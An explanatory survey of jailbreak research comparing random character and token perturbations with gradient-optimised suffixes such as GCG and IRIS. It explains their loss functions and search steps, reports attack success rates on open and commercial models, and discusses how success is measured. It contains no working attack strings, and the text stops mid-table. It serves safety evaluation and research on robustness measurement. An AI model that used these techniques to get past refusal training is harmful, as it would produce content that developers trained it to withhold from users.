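# Random versus optimised token perturbations as jailbreaks of instruction-tuned language models

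## What random and optimised perturbations are

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are persuasive prose, such as a role for the model to play or a fictional frame around the request. Others add meaningless text, such as a string of stray characters at the end of the request. Some attackers find these strings by running a search against a model, and others choose them at random. Both methods have produced harmful answers from widely used models, but this leaves open how much of the effect depends on the search and how much any meaningless string would achieve with enough attempts and lenient scoring.

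### From request to reply

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a language model as the mapping from the tokens so far to the next-token probabilities.

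After its initial training, a language model merely continues text. Developers train it further to follow requests, typically on instructions paired with good replies (instruction tuning), and usually also teach it to decline harmful requests. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes this refusal training as fine-tuning towards replies that people judge safe and towards refusing potentially harmful queries. The training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a harmful request, and those of a compliant answer unlikely, though usually not impossible. A perturbation is a change to the request that leaves its meaning recognisable, and it can shift these probabilities back towards compliance.

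How the software picks each token matters a good deal for what follows. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one. Otherwise it draws by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token is about 7.4 times as likely as the other at temperature 1, 2.7 times as likely at temperature 2, and 55 times as likely at temperature 0.5. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so temperature zero means greedy decoding. Ideally, repeating a request at temperature zero returns the same answer, while at higher temperatures each repeat is a new draw.

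In practice, a model run at temperature zero can still give different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this difference can change which token is chosen when the top two have nearly equal scores. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a comparison by Pape and colleagues that ran identical weights, changed only the software running them, and saw jailbreak success change by 8.9 percentage points. A gap of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

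### Characters, tokens and words

"Random text" can mean at least three kinds of text. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) use random characters from the printable ASCII set (roughly, what an English keyboard can type). They either insert the characters as one string or scatter single edits through the request, which anyone can do in a chat window.

The RandomToken baseline in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) replaces every token of a suffix with one drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary. This tends to produce word fragments, bits of code and pieces of foreign scripts, whereas a random keyboard string mostly splits into tokens of one or two characters. Drawing random tokens requires the model's token list, which is included with open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

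A perturbation can also consist of real words in a meaningless order, which requires no special access. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, includes an attack called Random Words that appends a run of unrelated dictionary words. The words were not optimised, but they are the same in every example, so the string is strictly arbitrary rather than random, and a result from it applies only to that string. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) uses "random tokens" even more loosely, for nonsense letters, emoji, special characters and ordinary words inserted by a language model.

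### Four grades of effort

In the simplest attack, the attacker makes one random change to a request and sends it once. The attacker can also try many times, with a fresh random change each time, and count the request as broken if any attempt works. Vega and colleagues allow 25 attempts per request, while Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, allow up to 10,000. The attempts are independent because the attacker uses the replies only to decide when to stop, not to construct later attempts.

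Random search uses the model's output to decide which random changes to keep. In the version by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the attacker starts with a 25-token suffix and changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position. The attacker keeps the change if it raises the log-probability that the reply will open with a chosen agreeable word, and otherwise discards it. The attacker can repeat this for up to 10,000 rounds. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, also uses gradients to estimate how each possible token swap would change the score, and shortlists swaps to test.

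| Grade of effort | How candidates arise | How the attacker chooses among them | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random change | By chance | No choice | Sending text |
| Many independent random changes | By chance | Any that worked | Sending text many times, and a way to recognise success |
| Random search | By chance, as variations on the current best | Keep a change if the model's score improves | The model's log-probabilities |
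| Gradient-guided search (GCG) | By chance, from a shortlist that gradients supply | Keep the candidate with the best score | The model's weights |

The candidates in every row are generated by chance, even in the last, since GCG tests a randomly drawn subset of its shortlist. The rows differ in how they choose among candidates, and a good part of the disagreement about "random" jailbreaks comes from confusing generation with selection. Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search inside a hand-written prompt to reach a 100% success rate, as judged by GPT-4, on Meta's Llama-2-Chat models of 2023. Such a search selects its suffix through a long series of comparisons based on the model's own probabilities, so its success is no evidence about a suffix drawn once at random. Nor do refusals of a few randomly drawn suffixes show that random methods are harmless. *SlotGCG* (2026) has an experiment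 called Random Multi-Position Insertion in which only the positions are random and the inserted tokens are optimised.

The way a perturbation is chosen matters so much because an attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the candidates. There are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ strings of ten printable characters, and about $10^{45}$ sequences of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Llama 2's. Random sampling can succeed only where working strings are fairly common, while a guided search can also find rare ones. So the success rate of independent random perturbations roughly measures how common working perturbations are around a given request, which only experiments can determine.

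Attacks that take more effort do not always need more access to the model. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) repeatedly adds independent random noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model until one attempt works. In terms of effort, this belongs with attacks that try many independent changes, but it needs the model's weights because chat windows do not accept vectors. An attacker can also run GCG on an open-weight model and paste the resulting suffix into a closed one, so finding a string may require different access from using it.

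### What an attack success rate counts

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, or ASR. Take $n$ harmful requests and allow up to $K$ attempts at each. A judge, which may be a keyword rule, a classifier, another language model or a person, labels each reply a success or a failure. In the notation of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, with $q_i$ for the $i$-th request, $y_{it}$ for the reply to attempt $t$ and $J$ for the judge,

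$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } t \le K \text{ has } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if at least one attempt on that request succeeded and 0 if none did. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because it measures the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. Suppose an attacker makes 25 attempts at each of 50 requests, and 10 of the requests yield one harmful reply each. The ASR is 20%, although only 10 of the 1,250 replies, or 0.8%, are harmful.

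Some papers count a request as jailbroken if any of the perturbations tried works on it, while others report the success rate of the single perturbation that works on the most requests. On the same data, the second figure can never be higher than the first. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use the label "Top-1" for both.

Now the arithmetic of repetition. Say that each attempt at some request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. All $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left:

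$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

If the model has the same 99% chance of refusing each attempt, then $p = 0.01$ and the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or about 22%. This chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches about 60% at 90 and 98% at 400.

With greedy decoding and a new perturbation for each attempt, $p$ is the share of possible perturbations that get the model to comply with the request. At higher temperatures, $p$ also depends on the random sampling of the reply, so a success could be due to either the perturbation or the sampling. The formula does not apply to random search or GCG, because each candidate is built from the previous one and the chance of success changes during the search.

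The formula can also mislead when applied to an average. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent identical prompts 100 times each and recorded safety failures in about 5.5% of replies at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. An average of 5.5% could mean that every prompt fails 5.5% of the time, or that 5.5% of prompts fail every time and the rest never do. After 25 attempts, the ASR would be about 76% in the first case and still 5.5% in the second. Real sets of requests lie in between. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on jailbreak data covering 159 requests. Each request followed the formula, but the average over requests usually rose much more slowly, because a minority with very small values of $p$ took far more attempts to succeed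 than the rest. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) likewise found that measured success rises with the number of replies sampled, with most of the rise coming early.

### The matched baseline

Suppose a paper reports that 90 attempts with random suffixes break 60% of requests, against 1% for the plain requests sent once. If every plain request has a 1% chance of succeeding per attempt, sending it 90 times would also have broken 60%, and the suffixes contributed nothing. Testing whether the suffixes help requires a matched baseline, which is the unchanged request with the same number of attempts, the same decoding settings and the same judge as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this baseline, comparing an attack that gets five answers per request with the plain request sent five times as well as once.

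Such baselines can be hard to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% of them produced at least one reply that the judge counted as a success. In an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, under a different judge. The 83% somewhat overstates the baseline's strength, because a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high and many of the requests are mild (one asks for tips on using adult dating apps). Their mildness helps explain why Chu and colleagues had already seen 31% succeed on a single plain attempt. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with 50 plainly harmful requests at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. None succeeded when sent once, but half did with 100 attempts each, according to a language-model judge. Other judges gave quite different figures.

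Repeated attempts give both the model and the judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as jailbreaks, independently each time, then by the same formula 39.5% of requests will appear jailbroken after 50 attempts even if none is. A matched baseline reveals this inflation if the judge errs equally often on the attack and the baseline. The judge may not do so here, since Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes draw more of the confused replies that judges mistake for compliance.

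Under greedy decoding, sending the same request 25 times ideally returns the same answer each time, so the matched baseline doesn't improve with repeated attempts. Comparing random edits with that baseline is a clean test of whether changing the text matters, but a poor test of whether random edits are worth the effort for an attacker, who could instead raise the temperature and resend the plain request. Vega and colleagues ran further tests at higher temperatures for this reason, and Hughes and colleagues compared their method with plain requests resampled 500 times.

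A comparison of random and optimised attacks should also match the computation they use. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes any attack by how many steps it takes and how many replies it samples at each step. GCG takes hundreds of steps and samples one reply at the end, while Best-of-N samples one reply at every step and never improves its prompt. Comparing them at one reply each gives GCG a huge hidden advantage, because that reply accounts for less than 0.01% of GCG's computation, by the paper's estimate. The paper therefore compares attacks at equal computation, and finds that moving some of it from searching to sampling raises success rates by up to 37 percentage points. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* accounts for the same imbalance by giving RandomToken many more iterations than GCG, because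 each RandomToken iteration takes much less computation.

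## Suffixes found with gradients

GCG, introduced by Zou and colleagues in 2023, is the standard example of an optimised attack, and most later work on optimised suffixes modifies it or uses it as a baseline. It starts from a filler suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and replaces one token at a time, usually for a few hundred steps. This requires a score that ranks suffixes and a way to find promising replacements without much computation.

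### The score

The obvious score, whether the reply is harmful, is of little use to a search. Almost every early suffix gets a refusal, so almost every candidate would score the same. Zou and colleagues instead measure how likely the reply is to open with an affirmative phrase that repeats the request. For the harmless request "write a poem about rain", the opening would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". Let $x_{1:n}$ be the tokens of the input, including the suffix, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ the tokens of the chosen opening. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

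$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(y_h \mid x_{1:n}, y_1,\dots,y_{h-1}).$$

A loss of 0 means that the model is certain to begin its reply with the target opening, and a loss of 2.3 means that it does so with probability 10%. The loss doesn't cover the rest of the reply, since a request has many possible answers. The method assumes that a model which has begun to comply will continue. The target opening repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise get the model to say "Sure" by changing the subject to something innocent.

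The loss is still only a proxy for success. For example, one hypothetical suffix might lead the model to give the first token of a ten-token opening a probability of 1% and each later token 99%, for a loss of about 4.7. Another might lead it to give every token 61%, for a loss of about 4.9. The first suffix has the lower loss, but under greedy decoding the model would almost certainly open with something else, probably a refusal. With the second, the model would produce the whole opening, because a token with more than half the probability is always the most probable one.

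### One step of the search

With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token. Running the model on all of them at every step would cost far too much, and this is where the gradient helps. Inside the software, each token is a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one at that token's own entry and zeros elsewhere. The model's arithmetic also works for fractions, so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry, and one backward pass through the model yields all the slopes together. If token $u$ now stands at some position and $g_v$ is the slope for token $v$ there, then swapping $u$ for $v$ changes the loss by roughly

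$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx g_v - g_u.$$

This estimate is a linear extrapolation. The slope describes the effect of mixing in a tiny amount of $v$, but a swap replaces the current token entirely, and the loss can curve a lot in between. GCG therefore uses the estimate only to make a shortlist. In the 2023 settings, it takes the 256 most promising tokens for each of the 20 positions, draws 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each and adopts the one with the lowest measured loss. Over 500 steps, it tests 256,000 suffixes.

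A toy example shows why the testing matters. Suppose the vocabulary has five words (apple, brick, cloud, drum, eagle) and the two-word suffix "apple brick" has a loss of 2.30. Eight single-word swaps are possible. The search uses the gradient to shortlist two swaps for each position, then draws three of those four.

| Swap | Loss predicted from the gradient | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| "cloud" in slot 1 | 1.10 | 2.60 |
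| "drum" in slot 1 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| "eagle" in slot 2 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| "cloud" in slot 2 | 1.90 | Not drawn |

The new suffix is "apple eagle", which raises the probability of the target opening from 10% to 30%. An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would have put "cloud" in slot 1 and lowered the probability to 7%. The next step recomputes the slopes, because the old ones applied only to the old suffix.

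To make one suffix work on many requests, GCG sums the losses and gradients over all of them. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far. GCG can also sum the losses and gradients over several models.

### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues ran their first tests on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open-weight models from 2023, using AdvBench, their set of 500 harmful instructions. They optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 requests. GCG succeeded on 99% of the requests with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. AutoPrompt, an earlier method with the same gradient shortlist, reached 95% and 45%. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance at each step and tests swaps only there.

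Two other gradient methods, PEZ and GBDA, did much worse. They adjust a continuous stand-in for the tokens and then convert it to text. Their success rates were 11% and 4% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2, even though each method generated 16 candidates per request and kept the best, so access to gradients is not enough to find an effective suffix. These failures also suggest that a badly chosen string does little to Llama 2, although the comparison included no random suffixes.

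In a harder test, the model had to produce a specified harmful sentence word for word, so success did not depend on a judge's leniency. GCG achieved this for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. The details of token selection matter most on this test.

A single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. The Llama 2 figure is odd, because suffixes each optimised for one request had worked only 56% of the time on that model.

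The result that made GCG famous was transfer, meaning success on models that the search never touched. Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open-weight model. They then sent 388 new requests to commercial models, with these success rates in per cent:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
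| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The fourth suffix in the last row is the other three joined together. The GPT and Claude models ran at temperature zero, so sending the plain request once is a fair baseline. PaLM 2 ran at temperature 0.9 with eight replies per input, which gave the last row up to 32 chances per request. Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models were easy to attack because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also saw signs of overfitting, as success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models levelled off.

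### Newer models and the question of size

All of those models are long out of date. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three later ones: Qwen2.5-0.5B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI (the last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters). They averaged the results of each attack over ten random seeds. With GPT-4o as judge, success on AdvBench fell with model size, from 62.6% to 39.9% to 4.0%. A keyword rule, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 93.3% and 68.7% for the first two models. Requests for harmful code worked more often, at 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3% by GPT-4o's judgement.

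Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, on the theory that larger models have more complicated loss landscapes. The data can't support this explanation because the three models come from three developers and differ in their safety training, and GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers.

Within one model family, however, larger models seem if anything easier to attack. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports that its GCG baseline, using 20-token suffixes, had a success rate of 58% on Llama 2 7B and 74% on Llama 2 13B, as judged by a keyword rule. *SlotGCG* reports 52% and 58% for the same two models after people checked the replies. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examined four models and found that suffixes carried over to other requests least often on the smallest,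 LLaMA-3.2-1B, and more often on Llama 2 7B and the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna.

The reappraisal also used a small search, testing 100 candidates per step for 200 steps. The total of 20,000 is about 8% of the 2023 budget. A longer search might therefore improve on the 4% success rate on GPT-OSS-20B, where plain requests almost never succeeded.

### Which tokens matter, and where they stand

If only a few tokens of an optimised suffix did the work, a random string would have a better chance of containing something equivalent. Mu and colleagues tested how much of a suffix is dead weight. They gave each of the $m$ suffix positions a mask value $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which scales that token's vector inside the model, and adjusted the masks during the search so as to minimise

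$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i.$$

The second term pushes every mask towards zero, so a mask stays high only where lowering it would hurt the attack. The method then deletes tokens with low masks and restores them if the loss goes up.

The method removed few tokens. On 50 AdvBench requests and three models (Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Vicuna-7B), it deleted an average of 4.1% of a 20-token suffix (less than one token) and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix (a little over two). The average success rate stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones, a difference within the noise. In one extreme case, 12 of 30 tokens could be deleted. Punctuation and function words tended to get the lowest mask values.

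The 7.5% pruning figure depends partly on the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the deletion threshold. The test also removes tokens without trying replacements, so it shows that most positions contribute, but not how many different tokens would have worked equally well at each position. The number of workable tokens per position determines how often a random string works.

*SlotGCG* instead examines where the tokens are placed. Its first experiment, on Llama 2 7B, inserted five tokens at each possible point in 50 requests, one point at a time, and ran 100 steps of GCG at each. The end of the request, where GCG normally places its tokens, never gave the lowest loss. If each request had 15 insertion points, all equally likely to give the lowest loss, the end would do so in about three of the 50 requests, and there would be a 3% chance that it never did. The experiment is therefore good evidence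 that the end is no better than other positions, but weaker evidence that it is worse.

The second experiment used 20 tokens at random positions and 500 steps. The successful placements reached a lower loss than ordinary GCG, and did so faster, but this comparison favours random placement because it leaves out the placements that failed.

The full method in *SlotGCG* uses attention, rather than chance, to decide where to insert tokens. It inserts a probe token at every point, records how much attention each probe receives just before the model starts its reply, and gives more of the 20 tokens to the points with more attention. GCG then optimises the tokens as usual. The success rate, as checked by people, rose from 52% to 80% on Llama 2 7B, from 58% to 78% on Llama 2 13B and from 56% to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, but didn't change on Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B. Single runs vary a lot with the random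 seed. Over five seeds on Llama 2 7B, success ranged from 44% to 68% with plain GCG and from 70% to 86% with the new placement.

In a side result, placing 20 random tokens at the high-attention points of a request changed Llama 2 7B's probabilities for the first word of its reply much more than placing the same tokens at the end. The larger change is not necessarily towards compliance, but it means that tests which only append random text may understate the effect it can have.

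### Do suffixes carry over to other requests and models?

Researchers call a suffix universal if it works on many requests, and transferable if it works on models other than the one used to find it. Results from 2023 suggested that GCG suffixes could be both if they were optimised over many requests and several models. But in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer among 13 open models and found it poor and inconsistent. Models whose safety training used preference optimisation, which teaches a model from comparisons between better and worse replies, resisted even suffixes that GCG had optimised directly on them. Models trained only to imitate good replies were easy to jailbreak, and most suffixes found on them also worked on new kinds of request.

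Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reached a more alarming conclusion by a different route. They optimised one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, on a single model, and then tried every suffix on every request. Let $J_{ij}$ be 1 if the suffix made for request $j$ works on request $i$, and 0 otherwise, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 2. From the same grid of $N^2$ results, with $N = 50$, one can compute three success rates:

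$$\text{own} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J_{ii}, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}, \qquad \text{best} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J_{ij}.$$

The "own" rate, which measures how often suffixes succeeded on the requests they were made for, was surprisingly the lowest of the three. On Llama 2 it was 34%, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama 3 the figures were 2% and 18%. Picking the best suffix also improved transfer to other models, from 22% to 82% on one version of Mistral and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna.

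Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were broadly effective in this way, which largely reconciles the two camps' findings. If 4 of 50 suffixes are strong, a team that draws three at random will miss all four 77% of the time and report poor transfer. A team that tries all 50 and reports the best will find excellent transfer in the same pool. Both teams would be right about what they measured. Selection does not account for the difference in training that Meade and colleagues found.

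Choosing the best suffix on the same requests used to score it inflates its score, but not by enough to explain the Llama 2 result. If every suffix worked on half of the requests, the best of 50 suffixes would score about 66% on a set of 50 requests by chance. A score of 88% requires suffixes that differ in strength. Chance could matter more for the 18% on Llama 3, which is nine requests out of 50. The transfer figures also depend on Huang and colleagues having chosen the best suffix separately for each target model. To do the same, an attacker would need 2,500 replies from the target and a judge to score them.

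Huang and colleagues offer three reasons why a suffix might do worse on the request it was optimised for than on others. The search is noisy and stops far from the optimum, so rerunning it with another seed gives a suffix of quite different strength. Some requests also yield stronger suffixes than others, a difference that persisted over ten reruns. The loss may also be a poor guide, so that the search gets stuck more easily on some requests than on others. The invented ten-token example above shows one way a lower loss can go with a worse attack. The odd Llama 2 result of 2023, where one shared suffix beat suffixes optimised for individual requests, fits the same pattern.

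Ball and colleagues supply the largest body of data on whether suffixes transfer between requests. They ran GCG 100 times, with different seeds, on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 pairs per model. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Similarity of meaning between the original and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success. The full statistical model, which also gave each request and each suffix its own baseline success rate, explained 61% to 79%. Transfer therefore depends mostly on how strong the suffix is and how vulnerable the model is on the new request. Inside the model, a strong suffix largely weakens the signal for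 refusal.

### Plain GCG on Llama 3 and on hardened models

The 2% on Llama 3 could mean that few working suffixes exist or that GCG fails to find them. Huang and colleagues have good evidence for the second. Their method, IRIS, keeps GCG's way of searching and changes the loss for a request $q$ with suffix $x$ to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}}(x) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid q, x) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat{r}^{\top} h)^2.$$

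Here $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests, and $h$ ranges over that activity in all layers at the last input token. The second term is large when the model is about to refuse. IRIS also replaces the stock opening used as the target $y$ with the reply the model itself gives when the refusal direction is removed from its activity. With $\beta = 0.75$, success on Llama 3 rose from 2% to 58% when each suffix was tested on the request it was optimised for, so plain GCG had missed many working suffixes.

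Even the 2% figure depends on how the attack is tested. *SlotGCG* reports a 56% success rate for plain GCG on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 checked replies during the search and stopped it at the first harmful one, so each request had many chances to count as a success. Huang and colleagues judged one reply to each finished suffix. This difference probably explains much of the gap, although the two models were also trained differently.

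Plain GCG did just as badly against circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that retrains a model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. On Llama 3 with this defence, GCG with full access to the weights succeeded on 2.5% of requests from HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful behaviours. Huang and colleagues reached 25% on the same set with one IRIS prompt optimised on ordinary Llama 3, and 65% when a request counted as a success if any of 50 prompts worked. Those prompts were developed from a hand-written text, but gibberish suffixes made by combining IRIS with GCG also worked on the defended model, with 74% success on 50 new AdvBench requests.

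Choosing the best of many plain GCG suffixes has not helped much against newer commercial models. Huang and colleagues made 50 suffixes on Llama 3, and the best one worked on 20% of new requests for GPT-3.5 and 2% for GPT-4o. When a request counted as a success if any of the 50 worked, the rate was 70% for GPT-3.5, still 2% for GPT-4o, and zero for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. In *SlotGCG*'s tests, a plain GCG suffix optimised on Vicuna with 50 requests worked on 0% of 388 requests for both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Better placement raised this to only 1.8% and 3.6%, respectively. The IRIS loss helped more. A single gibberish suffix optimised with it on Llama 3 worked on 22% of new requests for GPT-4o.

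## Twenty-five random edits per request on open models

An attacker who lacks the model weights and computation that GCG needs can still edit a request at random, send it and try again. Vega and colleagues tested this approach most directly. They tried 25 random edits of each harmful request on 17 models from 2023 and 2024, including Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.

### The design

The requests come from SORRY-Bench, a 2024 set of 450 requests spread evenly over 45 categories. Some are plainly criminal, while others seek help such as medical or legal advice, which many models give by design. Models therefore answer even unedited requests fairly often, and a successful attack on this benchmark is not always alarming.

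Vega and colleagues compared two families of random edits. String insertion adds one block of random characters before the request, after it or at a random point inside it. Character edits replace, insert or delete single characters at random places, and the number of edits is 5% of the prompt's length. The harmless request "Write a short poem about rain for my son" has 40 characters, so deletion would remove two of them and might produce "Write a shrt poem about ran for my son", which a person can still read easily.

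The main runs use greedy decoding, so any difference between the 25 attempts comes from the edits.

Vega and colleagues count a request as broken only if the judge marks more than a threshold share of its replies as compliant. This keeps occasional judge errors from adding up over 25 replies. They calibrated the threshold on 1,220 items labelled by people. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as compliant, a rule that requires one marked reply out of 25 will count 22% of the requests that the model always refuses as broken. Requiring two marked replies reduces this to 2.6%, but also misses more real successes. A request that truly succeeds on 4% of attempts passes the one-reply rule 64% of the time and the two-reply rule only 26% of the time. Human labels help researchers account for both kinds of error when choosing the threshold.

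### String insertion and character edits

Llama 3 8B complied with 106 of the 450 unedited requests (23.6%). The rate rose to 26.0% with 25 random suffixes per request and to 40.0% with 25 random deletions. On the other models too, character edits generally raised compliance more than inserted strings did.

The small gain from suffixes could easily be noise. It is a net gain of 11 requests, because a suffix can also turn compliance into refusal. Under McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results, a net gain of 11 is statistically significant only if fewer than 32 requests changed in total, counting both directions. The deletion gain of 74 requests would be significant even if all 450 had changed.

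Mistral 7B, which had much lighter safety training, complied with 65.3% of the unedited requests, and random suffixes raised this by 20.7 points to 86.0%. The contrast with Llama 3 is even larger as a share of the requests each model had refused, because Mistral refused far fewer to begin with. By this measure, the net gain from suffixes was about 3% for Llama 3 and 60% for Mistral. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) later reported a similar contrast for random invisible characters, which succeeded on 0% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Mistral 7B.

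Whether random suffixes jailbreak a model depends heavily on the model. Where refusal is weak, almost any perturbation works. On Llama 3, random suffixes had almost no effect under greedy decoding, and a clear effect required corrupting the words of the request itself.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even the 2.4 points may be too generous to suffixes. Let $\theta$ be the true share of requests broken and $p$ the share that the scoring reports. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unbroken requests that the scoring counts as broken, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of broken requests that it misses. The reported share is made up of the true successes it catches and the failures it miscounts. In the notation used here, the equation given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is

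$$p = (1-\text{FNR})\,\theta + \text{FPR}\,(1-\theta),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with the two error rates estimated from human labels.

If 100 of 450 requests are truly broken and both error rates are 10%, the scoring correctly flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 35 of the other 350, for a total of 125, or 27.8%. The formula corrects this to $(0.278-0.10)/0.80$, which is 22.2%, or 100 requests.

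With the error rates that Vega and colleagues estimated from their human labels, the greedy results for Llama 3 8B change as follows:

| Input | Reported rate | Corrected rate, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited request | 23.6% | 24% |
| Random suffix | 26.0% | 16% |
| Random deletion | 40.0% | 36% |

On these figures, random suffixes make Llama 3 safer, and about 12 points of the gain from deletion remain. False positives and false negatives nearly cancel for unedited requests but not for suffixes, where a correction this large requires a false positive rate above 10%. This is consistent with Chouldechova and colleagues' suspicion that judges misread replies to gibberish suffixes.

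The corrected rates are only an illustration, because the error rates are pooled over models. Pooling is understandable, since 1,220 labels spread evenly over 17 models would give only about 70 per model. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing such a correction across models requires a "judge-invariance assumption", that the judge errs equally often whichever model wrote the replies. There is reason to doubt this here, because a model that refuses in stock phrases is easier to judge than one that rambles after a string of gibberish.

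If the false positive rate for suffixes on Llama 3 were really 3%, with no missed successes, the corrected success rate for suffixes would be about 24%, the same as for unedited requests. The claim that suffixes make the model safer is therefore fragile. The deletion result is much more robust, because the false positive rate would have to be at least 21% to eliminate the gain.

### Resending the plain request

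The greedy runs leave out the attacker's simpler option of raising the temperature and resending the plain request. In the sampled runs by Vega and colleagues, most of the advantage of random edits on Llama 3 8B disappears at temperature 1:

| Input | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
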